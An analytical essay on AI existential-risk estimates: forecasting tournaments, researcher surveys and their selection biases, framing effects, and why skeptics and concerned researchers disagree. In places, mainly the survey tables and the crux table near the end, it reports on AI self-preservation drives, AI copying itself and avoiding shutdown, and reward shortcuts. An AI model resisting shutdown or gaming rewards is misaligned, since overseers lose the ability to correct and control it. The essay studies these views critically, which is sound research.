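Carlsmith calls his own numbers unstable and says his central estimate moves between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should give such numbers no weight. They see three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to someone who doubts it: counting similar past events, deriving it from a reliable theory, or pointing to a good record of personal judgment.

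Estimates of asteroid risk combine the first two. Astronomers can estimate how often large impacts occur from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and they can use physics to work out roughly how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. For AI, we can learn little from past animal extinctions or the industrial revolution about whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it, and nobody has a trustworthy theory of how technology and governments will develop.

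Estimates of the risk therefore rest on judgment, and they vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too low to distinguish from zero on the published graph. Few participants changed their minds, despite months of discussion and the offer of money for persuading others.

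A good track record can't show who is right about very rare events, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes exaggerated estimates of them. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event they forecast, but one never reports less than 1 percent. With a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts before the better forecaster was 95 percent likely to be ahead. But a forecaster who says zero and is wrong can receive an infinite penalty, so anyone unsure of their estimate has a reason to report the higher end of it.

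This is a strong case against treating 3 percent as a measurement. But one of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers pointed out that the uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast about something unprecedented. They answer the general point in a footnote, saying that only people who want to limit others' freedom have to justify their estimates. That may be a good principle for a liberal democracy, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. Carlsmith adds that people who give no number are still making a bet by how they act.

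Another reader raised a problem that seems worse for the forecasters. We can ask how likely an asteroid is to hit the Earth if nobody acts, but the same question makes little sense for AI, which won't exist unless people build it. Making a system do what its users want is also part of making a good product, so forecasters cannot cleanly separate progress in AI from work on its safety. Two people who both say 5 percent may be assuming very different efforts at prevention.

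Narayanan and Kapoor would trust superforecasters more than AI experts if they had to choose. The superforecasters in the same tournament have since turned out to have underestimated AI's progress at the Mathematical Olympiad even more than the domain experts did. One mathematics question is little evidence about forecasts of extinction, but it weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters' lower estimates.

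Governments have often dealt with unprecedented dangers without a reliable probability. During the Cold War, RAND developed strategies for preventing nuclear catastrophe, although there had never been a war between nuclear powers. People have refrained from human cloning mainly for ethical reasons. RAND (2024) assessed AI alongside nuclear war and asteroid impacts in a study of global catastrophic risks, though only asteroid impacts have a well-grounded frequency. If a reliable probability were required for acting, much of this would have been illegitimate. But governments don't always act well under such uncertainty. Carlsmith thinks the retreat from nuclear power after its accidents plausibly did more harm than good.

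Vermeer's team was also skeptical of extinction forecasts and asked what an AI would need in order to cause extinction. The answer suggests what is worth protecting whether the risk is 5 percent or 0.05 percent, such as chemical plants and the means to launch nuclear weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise favor policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They disagree with people worried about extinction largely over expensive policies that only a high probability could justify.

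### When the loss is infinite

Yampolskiy answers people who think superintelligence is almost certainly impossible by making the potential loss so large that the probabilities no longer matter. He treats the universe as having infinite value, so that even a minute chance of losing it seems to outweigh the skeptics' doubts. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs everything else.

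But if the loss is infinite, every probability above zero counts equally, whether it is one in a trillion or one in two. The argument would therefore justify any safety measure, however absurd. It would also justify the opposite measures. In replying to skeptics who think other problems are more important, Yampolskiy says that a safe superintelligence might solve all the other existential threats. In that case, delaying AI also carries some tiny probability of an infinite loss, from a plague or a war that a superintelligence would have prevented. I. J. Good thought human survival depended on building such a machine early. Since both delaying AI and building it risk an infinite loss, the calculation can't show which is better.

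The case for concern can do without infinity. Count only the 8 billion people now alive and, for illustration, value each life at $1 million, so that extinction would cost $8,000 trillion. A policy is worth its price if

$$p \times f \times L > C,$$

where $p$ is the probability of extinction, $f$ is the fraction of that risk the policy removes, $L$ is the loss and $C$ is the cost. A research program that costs $1 billion and removes 1 percent of the risk is worthwhile if $p$ is above about 1 in 80,000. The median AI expert and the median superforecaster in the tournament would both approve it easily. A halt to AI development that costs $100 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year, and removes half the risk is worthwhile only if $p$ is above 2.5 percent. The expert at 3 percent would approve that, and the superforecaster at 0.38 percent would not.

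The result still depends on $f$ and $C$, which are also guesses, and a skeptic may think that a given program would remove none of the risk. But evidence could help answer these questions. The example also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about the most drastic policies, where the decision can depend on the difference between two unreliable numbers.

### The harms AI does now

Many critics would spend the $1 billion on something else. Richards and colleagues argued that talk of extinction may keep people from dealing with the damage AI does today, and Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* argues that society should address AI's more urgent harms first. Some critics go further and say that the warnings serve the industry. The critics' best argument is that work on superintelligence lacks the feedback available to people who work on present harms.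 When a biased program turns down a job applicant, there is a victim, a mechanism and often a known remedy, so people who work on the problem can find out whether they are helping.

A researcher quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* replies that all other efforts are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. The strength of this reply depends mostly on how likely extinction is. If the chance is 5 percent, a program that protects people from discrimination keeps 95 percent of its expected value. The researcher thinks that disempowerment and extinction could be more likely than not, which would give the reply more force.

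The claim that worrying about existential risk distracts from AI's present harms is easier to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom, on how different presentations of AI's risks affect people's concerns. Participants who read dramatic warnings were just as worried about present problems, and were consistently more concerned about bias, misinformation and job losses than about a possible catastrophe.

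The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats this as proof that the distraction claim is false. The experiments are strong evidence against one version of the claim, in which frightening stories make the public forget about today's harms. They provide much less evidence about institutions. A person can hold two worries at once, but a legislature has limited time, and a foundation can't give the same dollar to two projects. In comments published by the University of Zurich, Hoes concluded more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Finding out whether existential risk has crowded out other work would require tracking funding, staffing and legislation.

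Talk of extinction may in fact fail to hold people's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centered on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilization, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't see where they fit into the story. They found that concern about AI rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for organizations that want more public engagement with AI, so they have an interest in finding messages that work, but this doesn't obviously favor one kind of harm over another. If they are right, even someone who cares only about extinction has a reason to talk about present harms.

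Some policies would serve both causes. Vermeer thinks that responsible development practices that reduce the risk of extinction would also reduce lesser, more certain harms. The two sides compete mainly over measures that serve only one cause, such as research on how a superintelligence might behave or compensation for workers who lose their jobs.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, questions whether existential risk is a separate cause from what people normally call ethical or social risks. People usually picture an existential catastrophe as decisive, a sudden event such as a takeover by a superintelligence. She proposes that it could also be accumulative, with many smaller ethical and social harms building up until society passes a critical threshold. On this view, someone who works on misinformation may be working on existential risk, and a skeptic who finds the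 robot takeover absurd has not yet addressed every threat model.

Whether harms accumulate depends on how fast society repairs them. Suppose AI adds 3 units of damage a year and society collapses at 50. If institutions repair a tenth of the existing damage each year, the total levels off at 30 and society never collapses. If they repair only a twentieth, the total rises toward 60 and passes 50 in the 35th year, even though AI adds the same damage each year as in the first case. Skeptics can reasonably say that societies have absorbed a great deal of damage from earlier technologies, and that nobody knows where the threshold is or whether there is one. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is therefore at least as hard to quantify as the takeover scenario, but it has the practical advantage that people can already measure many of the individual harms and check whether repairs are keeping up.

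## How many researchers are skeptical

In one large survey, nearly half of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. In another, about 3 percent named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI. These results are compatible, though the first suggests more alarm. Someone can see a 10 percent chance of disaster and still worry more about harm that is already happening.

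### Four ways to ask about extinction

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports on the 2023 survey. In October of that year, they wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them (15 percent) took part.

Nearly all the respondents answered two questions about the worst outcomes. For the first, they had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they divided 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". For the second, each person received one of three versions at random. In the basic version, respondents estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction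 or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humans.

| Question (2023) | Median answer | Share answering 10 percent or more |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| The same, "within the next 100 years" | 5% | 41% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causes it | 10% | 51% |

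The median in the last row is twice as high as the median for extinction from AI by any route, though a different group answered each question. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, because it is one of those routes. The difference is smaller than it looks, because answers bunch at round numbers such as 5 and 10. The median would jump from 5 to 10 if only 4 percent more of the respondents answered 10 percent or more, and a gap of that size between two random groups could be chance.

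People often quote the higher figure. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, says the median view among researchers surveyed by AI Impacts is "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". In 2023 only one of four questions had a median that high, and it covered severe disempowerment as well as death. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that nobody knows how much of the probability was for literal extinction, but that there is some evidence it was a small part.

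Other answers from 2023 were more favorable to skeptics. Fifty-five percent of respondents said people's concerns about future AI risks come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research, and 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But nearly half of these optimists put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more, so optimism about AI doesn't reliably show that someone dismisses the danger.

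### What worries researchers most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They think it treats researchers as though they had privileged access to the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. They also note that the organization behind the 2023 survey focuses on existential risk.

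The team at University College London (UCL) first described its own survey in *Visions, values, voices* (2025). In June and July 2024 the team emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers, and it analyzed 4,260 responses. The survey included an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers into 51 categories, assigning up to three categories to each answer. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Existential risk came to 3.4 percent.

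That figure depends on how the team drew the categories. The team counted "alignment and control" (4.0 percent), "advanced AI" (2.0), "safety" (1.6) and "disempowerment" (1.0) separately. The "safety" category included the answer that AGI is approaching and we are not ready for it, which sounds a lot like a worry about existential risk. If no answer fell into more than one category, adding these four to the original figure gives 12 percent, slightly more than malicious use. Some of those answers are surely about milder problems, so 12 percent is an upper limit on the share about existential risk.

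Karanam, a member of the team, draws a stronger conclusion in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answering that the survey suggests they are not. But a question about people's greatest worry can't show that they are unconcerned about everything else. By the same reasoning, 96 percent of AI researchers would be unconcerned about privacy, because only 4.0 percent named it. When the UCL team instead offered a list of possible harms, 65 percent selected the use of personal data without consent, according to Tech Brew (2025).

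O'Donovan and colleagues also infer that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as a potential superintelligence. That doesn't fit easily with their finding that 51 percent agreed AGI is inevitable and only 24 percent disagreed. But the team did not define AGI, so some of those who agreed may have had something fairly ordinary in mind.

### Ten invented answers

Suppose ten researchers give these probabilities that AI will cause human extinction or something similar:

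0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 percent.

The fifth and sixth answers are both 5, so the median is 5 percent. The answers add up to 163, so the mean is 16.3 percent. Four of the ten researchers gave 10 percent or more. Suppose someone then asks all ten what worries them most about AI. The researcher at 80 percent says extinction. The one at 40 percent, whose daughter works as a translator, says jobs. The others mention concerns such as misinformation and privacy.

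A journalist could accurately report that the typical researcher sees a 5 percent risk, that researchers put the risk at 16 percent on average, that 40 percent of them see at least a one-in-ten chance of disaster, or that only 10 percent name extinction as their main worry. The number of skeptics also depends on the definition. Two of the ten researchers see no risk at all, and six put it below 10 percent.

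The real answers were similarly skewed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2 percent for the basic extinction question in 2023, compared with the median of 5 percent. In the invented group, the two highest answers contribute almost three quarters of the mean. If the researcher who answered 80 percent had not responded, the mean would have been 9.2 percent and the median still 5. The median therefore better describes the typical researcher. The mean is more useful to someone who has to act and thinks all ten researchers are equally likely to be right.

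### Whether scaling leads to AGI

The third survey is about claim 1, that people will build AI able to cause a catastrophe. A panel convened by AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi, surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). The Decoder reports that 67 percent were from academia and 53 percent from North America. O'Donovan and colleagues quote the best-known result, that 76 percent thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

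This result strongly supports LeCun's 2025 statement that scaling up language models won't be enough to reach human-level AI. But it covers only one route to AGI, so the 76 percent could include people who expect a new method to succeed within ten years. It also doesn't measure views on what AGI would do. In the same survey, 77 percent put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. A person could choose that because AGI seems dangerous or because it seems like a fantasy.

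### The people who didn't answer

Most of the researchers invited to take these surveys did not respond. In the AI Impacts survey, 15 percent replied, and 47 percent of those saw at least a 10 percent risk, which is about 7 percent of everyone invited. The true share would be 7 percent if none of the others saw a risk that high, and 92 percent if all of them did. The 47 percent figure represents the whole group only if the people who replied have similar views to those who didn't.

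AI Impacts did more than most to limit selection bias. It told people only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress", and it paid them to take part. About 95 percent of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. The best evidence against selection bias comes from respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have replied out of concern about existential risk, and their median estimate was also 5 percent.

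That is a good answer to the suspicion that worried people inflated the result, but it helps less with the opposite problem, that researchers who find the whole subject silly may refuse to take part. In 2024, AI Impacts asked people who had declined to take part to explain why. Only twelve did, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as campaigns to slow AI down. AI Impacts considers it unlikely that people with such motives make up as much as 10 percent of nonrespondents. If they did, and all of them would give an extremely bad outcome less than a 5 percent chance, the share giving it at least a 5 percent chance would fall from 58 to 53 percent, and the median would barely change. This assumes that the remaining nonrespondents resemble the people who replied.

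The UCL survey is more exposed to this problem. Its stated response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started. Of the people invited, 5.3 percent finished, and 4.3 percent were included in the analysis. AI Impacts compares its 15 percent response rate with a UCL rate of 4 percent. That isn't quite fair, because the 15 percent includes people who answered only part of the survey. The closest comparison is between the 14 percent who reached the last question of the AI Impacts survey and the 5.3 percent who finished the UCL survey. O'Donovan and colleagues, who offered no payment for the UCL survey, assume some self-selection.

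### How much the wording matters

In the 2023 survey, forecasts depended heavily on how the question was framed. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. When they asked other respondents the same question about every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are almost seventy years apart, and Grace and colleagues don't know why.

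Estimates of small probabilities may be even more sensitive to how the question is presented. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment with college graduates in which estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million. The people who gave the low estimates had first seen examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. If researchers react in the same way, their median estimate of 5 percent provides very little information.

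AI Impacts doubts that they do. It knows of only one experiment with this result, and argues that a researcher who meant 0.0001 percent would round it to 0 or 1, not 5. It also found that respondents who had thought most about smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities than the rest, although they had presumably come across other unlikely events while thinking about it. These are reasonable points, but it would be easy to test this by showing half the respondents in the next survey the lightning example.

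### Who counts as an expert

The UCL team invited anyone who had written a recent paper in any of four areas of AI, including social scientists who study AI and scientists who use it as a tool. AI Impacts invited only people who had published in leading venues. Neither survey required respondents to know anything about AI safety. A skeptic could object that they know too little about the technology's limits, and a worried researcher could object that they know too little about the arguments for danger.

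Narrower groups give very different results:

- In a 2022 survey of computational linguists that Grace and colleagues cite, 36 percent agreed that decisions by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 64 percent disagreed. Only about 5 percent of the people in the target group took part.
- Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.
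- The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard University gave a median of about 50 percent on a question adapted from AI Impacts. These people had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, so their answers say little about anyone else.

Some surveys count people as experts because they work on the risks themselves. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts. People could qualify with two years in a relevant job, including jobs in AI governance or safety, and participants could nominate colleagues. This is a sensible way to find people who have thought about harm, but a bad way to count skeptics, because someone who thinks the harm is imaginary is less likely to take such a job.

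The AI Impacts survey accepted only numbers, so respondents who thought no number was justified had to give one they didn't believe or leave the question blank. When the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg put it at 60 to 80 percent, and others called the risk low and the evidence very weak. A third group said that far too little is known to make an estimate, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

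### How soon the answers age

Researchers' timelines have changed more than their estimates of the danger. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by Grace and colleagues, the date by which respondents saw a 50 percent chance of machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. But the median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and the mean fell from 14 percent in 2022 to 9 percent in 2023. Faster progress than researchers expected has not necessarily made them much more frightened.

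The UCL and AI Impacts figures may be out of date, since they all predate the shutdown experiments of 2025 and the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, observes that it has become very hard to find concrete tasks that colleagues feel sure AI won't be able to do anytime soon. That is one person's impression, but it suggests that at least the answers about timing are out of date.

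Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a more recent poll, in which Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between October 1 and 9, 2026. About 22 percent said that AGI already exists, and another 44 percent expected it within five years. Asked whether a self-improving AI could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 30 percent found it very plausible, 33 percent somewhat plausible and 8 percent not at all plausible. Yet 52 percent thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and almost half expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be good. With 103 respondents, each figure could be off by up to 10 points even in a random sample. The questions also differ from those in the earlier polls, so the results can't be used to measure how far opinion has moved.

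### Majorities and consensus

Skeptics are a majority of AI researchers under some definitions and a minority under others.

| What the skeptic thinks | Share of respondents | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk isn't the main worry | 88 to 97% | O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 |
| Scaling up current approaches probably won't produce AGI | 76% | AAAI, 2025 |
| Concern about future AI risks is largely a misunderstanding | 55% | Grace and colleagues, 2023 |
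| The chance of extinction or a similar outcome is below 10 percent | 49 to 62% | Same |
| The chance of an extremely bad outcome is below 5 percent | 42% | Same |
| Safety research doesn't deserve higher priority than it has | 30% | Same |
| AGI isn't inevitable | 24% | O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 |

The skeptics in the fourth row may or may not be a majority. On one of the four questions, they make up 49 percent, with a margin of error of about 4 points before accounting for nonresponse. The definitions of skepticism that produce large majorities are also the easiest to meet, and many people who worry about catastrophe would meet them. None of the questions isolates people who consider the danger unfounded, which is the strongest form of skepticism.

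AI researchers do not agree on the size of the risk. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 58 percent of respondents gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome and 42 percent gave it less, so it is wrong to say that researchers as a group either dismiss the danger or agree that it is serious. Climate scientists, by contrast, are nearly unanimous that human activity is warming the planet.

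Researchers come closest to agreeing that AI safety needs more work. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 70 percent of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49 percent in 2016. Similarly, 78 percent of respondents in Field's survey wanted technical researchers to be concerned about catastrophic risks. But Grace and colleagues defined safety research as any work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, so someone who wanted more research on bias could agree without believing in an AI takeover. Their respondents also didn't generally think that the alignment problem, as Russell describes it, was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. The majority who support more safety work is large but not a consensus, and it includes many skeptics.

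## Why researchers disagree about the risk

Researchers may disagree about the risk because many of them have never studied the arguments that AI is dangerous. If so, people should become more worried as they learn more, and long discussions should bring the two sides together. The two sides may also trust different kinds of evidence, and discussion may not change that. A third possibility is that people believe what suits their careers or their friends. There is some evidence on the first two explanations but very little on the third, although each side readily uses that explanation against the other.

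### Field's survey

Field emailed his survey to 1,090 people and received 111 responses, or about 10 percent. Most of the people he invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He also wrote to about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the safety researchers in ERA, a Cambridge fellowship that he took part in and that funded the survey.

Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety. Then they rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral. These are the results for eight of the statements, slightly shortened:

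| Statement | Share who agree | Mean, safety researchers | Mean, academics | Mean, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
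| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who thought future AIs will be tools also tended to think that the risks are overstated, that we can turn off an AI that misbehaves, and that AGI should come soon. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. People with the opposite view, of AI as an uncontrollable agent, expect self-preservation drives to emerge and want researchers to be concerned. Field concludes that some of the disagreement about safety comes from different ideas of what AI is.

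These beliefs go together, but respondents don't divide neatly into two camps. The statements about tools and about self-preservation drives nearly contradict each other. If everyone who leaned towards one had leaned equally far away from the other, the two sample averages would add up to 6. They add up to 6.45, so some people must have leaned towards both, or towards one without rejecting the other. Respondents who call the risks overstated but still want researchers to be concerned fall somewhere between the two views.

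### How much familiarity explains

Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with its premises. Many respondents didn't know its vocabulary, and 63 percent had either never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. The paper's abstract exaggerates this unfamiliarity by stating that only 21 percent "had heard of" the term, when 21 percent is the share who knew it fairly well or well. In fact, 37 percent knew at least a little about it, and others had heard of it.

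The link between familiarity and concern is also weak. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23. Differences in familiarity therefore account for about 5 percent of the variation in people's answers.

Even this weak correlation may come largely from a few people. About 9 percent of respondents were safety researchers, which would be ten people if everyone had answered the question about their job. But every average in the safety researchers' column is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Most of the safety researchers came from the one fellowship. They would know the vocabulary of their own field, and almost all rejected the claim that the risks are overstated.

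A rough calculation shows how much difference they could make. Suppose safety researchers are 8 percent of the sample and rate their familiarity 2.5 points higher than everyone else does, on a scale where ratings typically vary by 1.4 points. In the survey, they scored about 1.76 points lower on "overstated", where ratings vary by 1.19. If familiarity made no difference at all within either group, the correlation for the whole sample would still be about

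$$-\frac{0.08 \times 0.92 \times 1.76 \times 2.5}{1.19 \times 1.4} \approx -0.19.$$

That is most of the −0.23. The 2.5 and 1.4 are guesses, so this doesn't prove that familiarity has no effect among ordinary researchers. To find out, someone would have to repeat the analysis without the safety researchers.

Another of Field's comparisons is a little stronger. Only 15 percent of the people who knew "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people) agreed that we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. The seven safety researchers' ratings add up to only 9, so none of them can have agreed. If all seven knew the term, leaving them out would raise the 15 percent to a little over 20. That is still well below 41 percent, but only about twenty people would be left in the group, so the remaining gap could be due to chance.

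It is also unclear whether researchers learn the terms before or after they come to see AI as dangerous. Someone persuaded by the arguments for danger will probably read more and learn the terms, while someone who finds the first article silly will stop there. A person can also know an idea without knowing its name. About half of respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, although few of them knew the term well.

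Field tested the effect of information directly by giving each respondent one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were an excerpt from Stuart Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, and a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, included for comparison, was a *WIRED* article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Respondents were slightly more worried afterwards, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. They found Russell's text the most convincing.

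Only 87 people continued past this part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The reading also took less than five minutes. Field thinks the result supports the idea that people have robust worldviews, which fits poorly with his other suggestion that the skeptics mainly lack information. Some of their comments suggest they understood the reading and rejected its method. One complained that "they extrapolate naively" from a graph, and another that there was no evidence, just dramatic storytelling.

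### Whether conversation helps

A conversation gives people more time to think and lets them raise objections. *Interviews*, the website of a project by the researcher Vael Gates, covers conversations with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, another leading conference, and didn't select them for a known interest in safety. Researchers could still decline to take part.

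Gates asked researchers what they thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Fifty-five called it valid at some point in the conversation and 40 never did. Those who rejected it often said that ordinary development would solve the problem, that testing would catch it, or that people don't share one another's goals perfectly either. People often accept the argument the first time they hear it. Thirty of the 55 who accepted it had never heard of AI alignment. Having heard of the field made only a small difference. By a rough count, about six in ten of those who had heard of it accepted the argument, compared with about half of those who hadn't.

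Researchers' fields may also have influenced their views. More than 60 percent of those in reinforcement learning and robotics accepted the argument at some point, compared with fewer than half of those in computer vision and language processing. Reinforcement learning researchers train agents to earn rewards and often see them find unintended shortcuts, which may make the argument seem less far-fetched. However, each area included few people, and many worked in more than one.

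During the interviews, 9 of the 30 people who said at some point that AGI would never happen also gave an estimate of when it might. Five to six months later, 51 percent of the interviewees reported that the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent had done something new at work because of it. The follow-up results are much more encouraging than those of Field's reading experiment, but there was no comparison group, and a "lasting effect" could mean only that someone now thinks about the subject more often. People may also have wanted to be polite to an interviewer who obviously cared about the subject.

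### Eight weeks of argument

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that four months of discussion in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had hardly changed either side's views. Critics suggested that the participants had spent too little time on AI, or that the superforecasters had never heard the best case for concern.

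In April and May 2023 the institute organized an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which recruited eleven skeptics and eleven concerned participants. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. The organizers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 percent.

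Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each of them also had a call with someone from the other group, and the two tried to summarize each other's views. Most skeptics also attended question sessions with AI risk experts, including one from DeepMind. At the end, both groups could describe the other side's best arguments much as that side would have.

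After the debate, the skeptics and the concerned participants still disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median skeptic's estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six cited how governments and the public had responded to GPT-4, so the debate itself accounted for little of the change.

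This is good evidence that these skeptics were not simply ignorant of the arguments, but weaker evidence about researchers in general. The organizers chose people who disagreed strongly, and the skeptics had already been through the four-month tournament without becoming worried, so anyone it could have persuaded was excluded. Gates spoke mostly to researchers who had never had such a conversation, which may be why more of them reported a change.

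Scientists who take part in adversarial collaborations on other subjects don't often give up their theories either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of participants reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 percent that they hadn't, and about 41 percent said it was complicated. Some in the last group thought they now understood better when each theory holds. The comparison with AI is limited, though, because most of those disputes are about experiments that people can run.

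### What would change their minds

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants to find cruxes, defined in this project as questions about events by 2030 whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. A good crux has to be uncertain as well as important. Suppose Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent and sees a 35 percent chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28 percent, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7 percent. Her current estimate is the average of these two, weighted by their probabilities: $0.35 \times 28 + 0.65 \times 15.7 \approx 20$. A question that could double her estimate but had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a "yes" would be much less useful, because the answer would almost certainly be "no" and her estimate would barely change.

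The participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising ones. The table gives the median forecasts for some of them. Because each median may come from a different person, the figures in a row may not average out exactly.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event (concerned) | Their estimate of catastrophe if it happens / if it doesn't | Chance of the event (skeptics) | Their estimate of catastrophe if it happens / if it doesn't |
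|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Superforecasters change their minds | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| War between major powers | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Progress towards technologies that could cause extinction | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |

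The question about evaluators was one of the best for bringing the two groups' estimates closer. The skeptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments, but if evaluators such as METR found these abilities in a real system, the median skeptic's estimate would rise tenfold. If nobody had found them by 2030, the concerned group would be somewhat reassured. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the answer would, on average, narrow a typical disagreement only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

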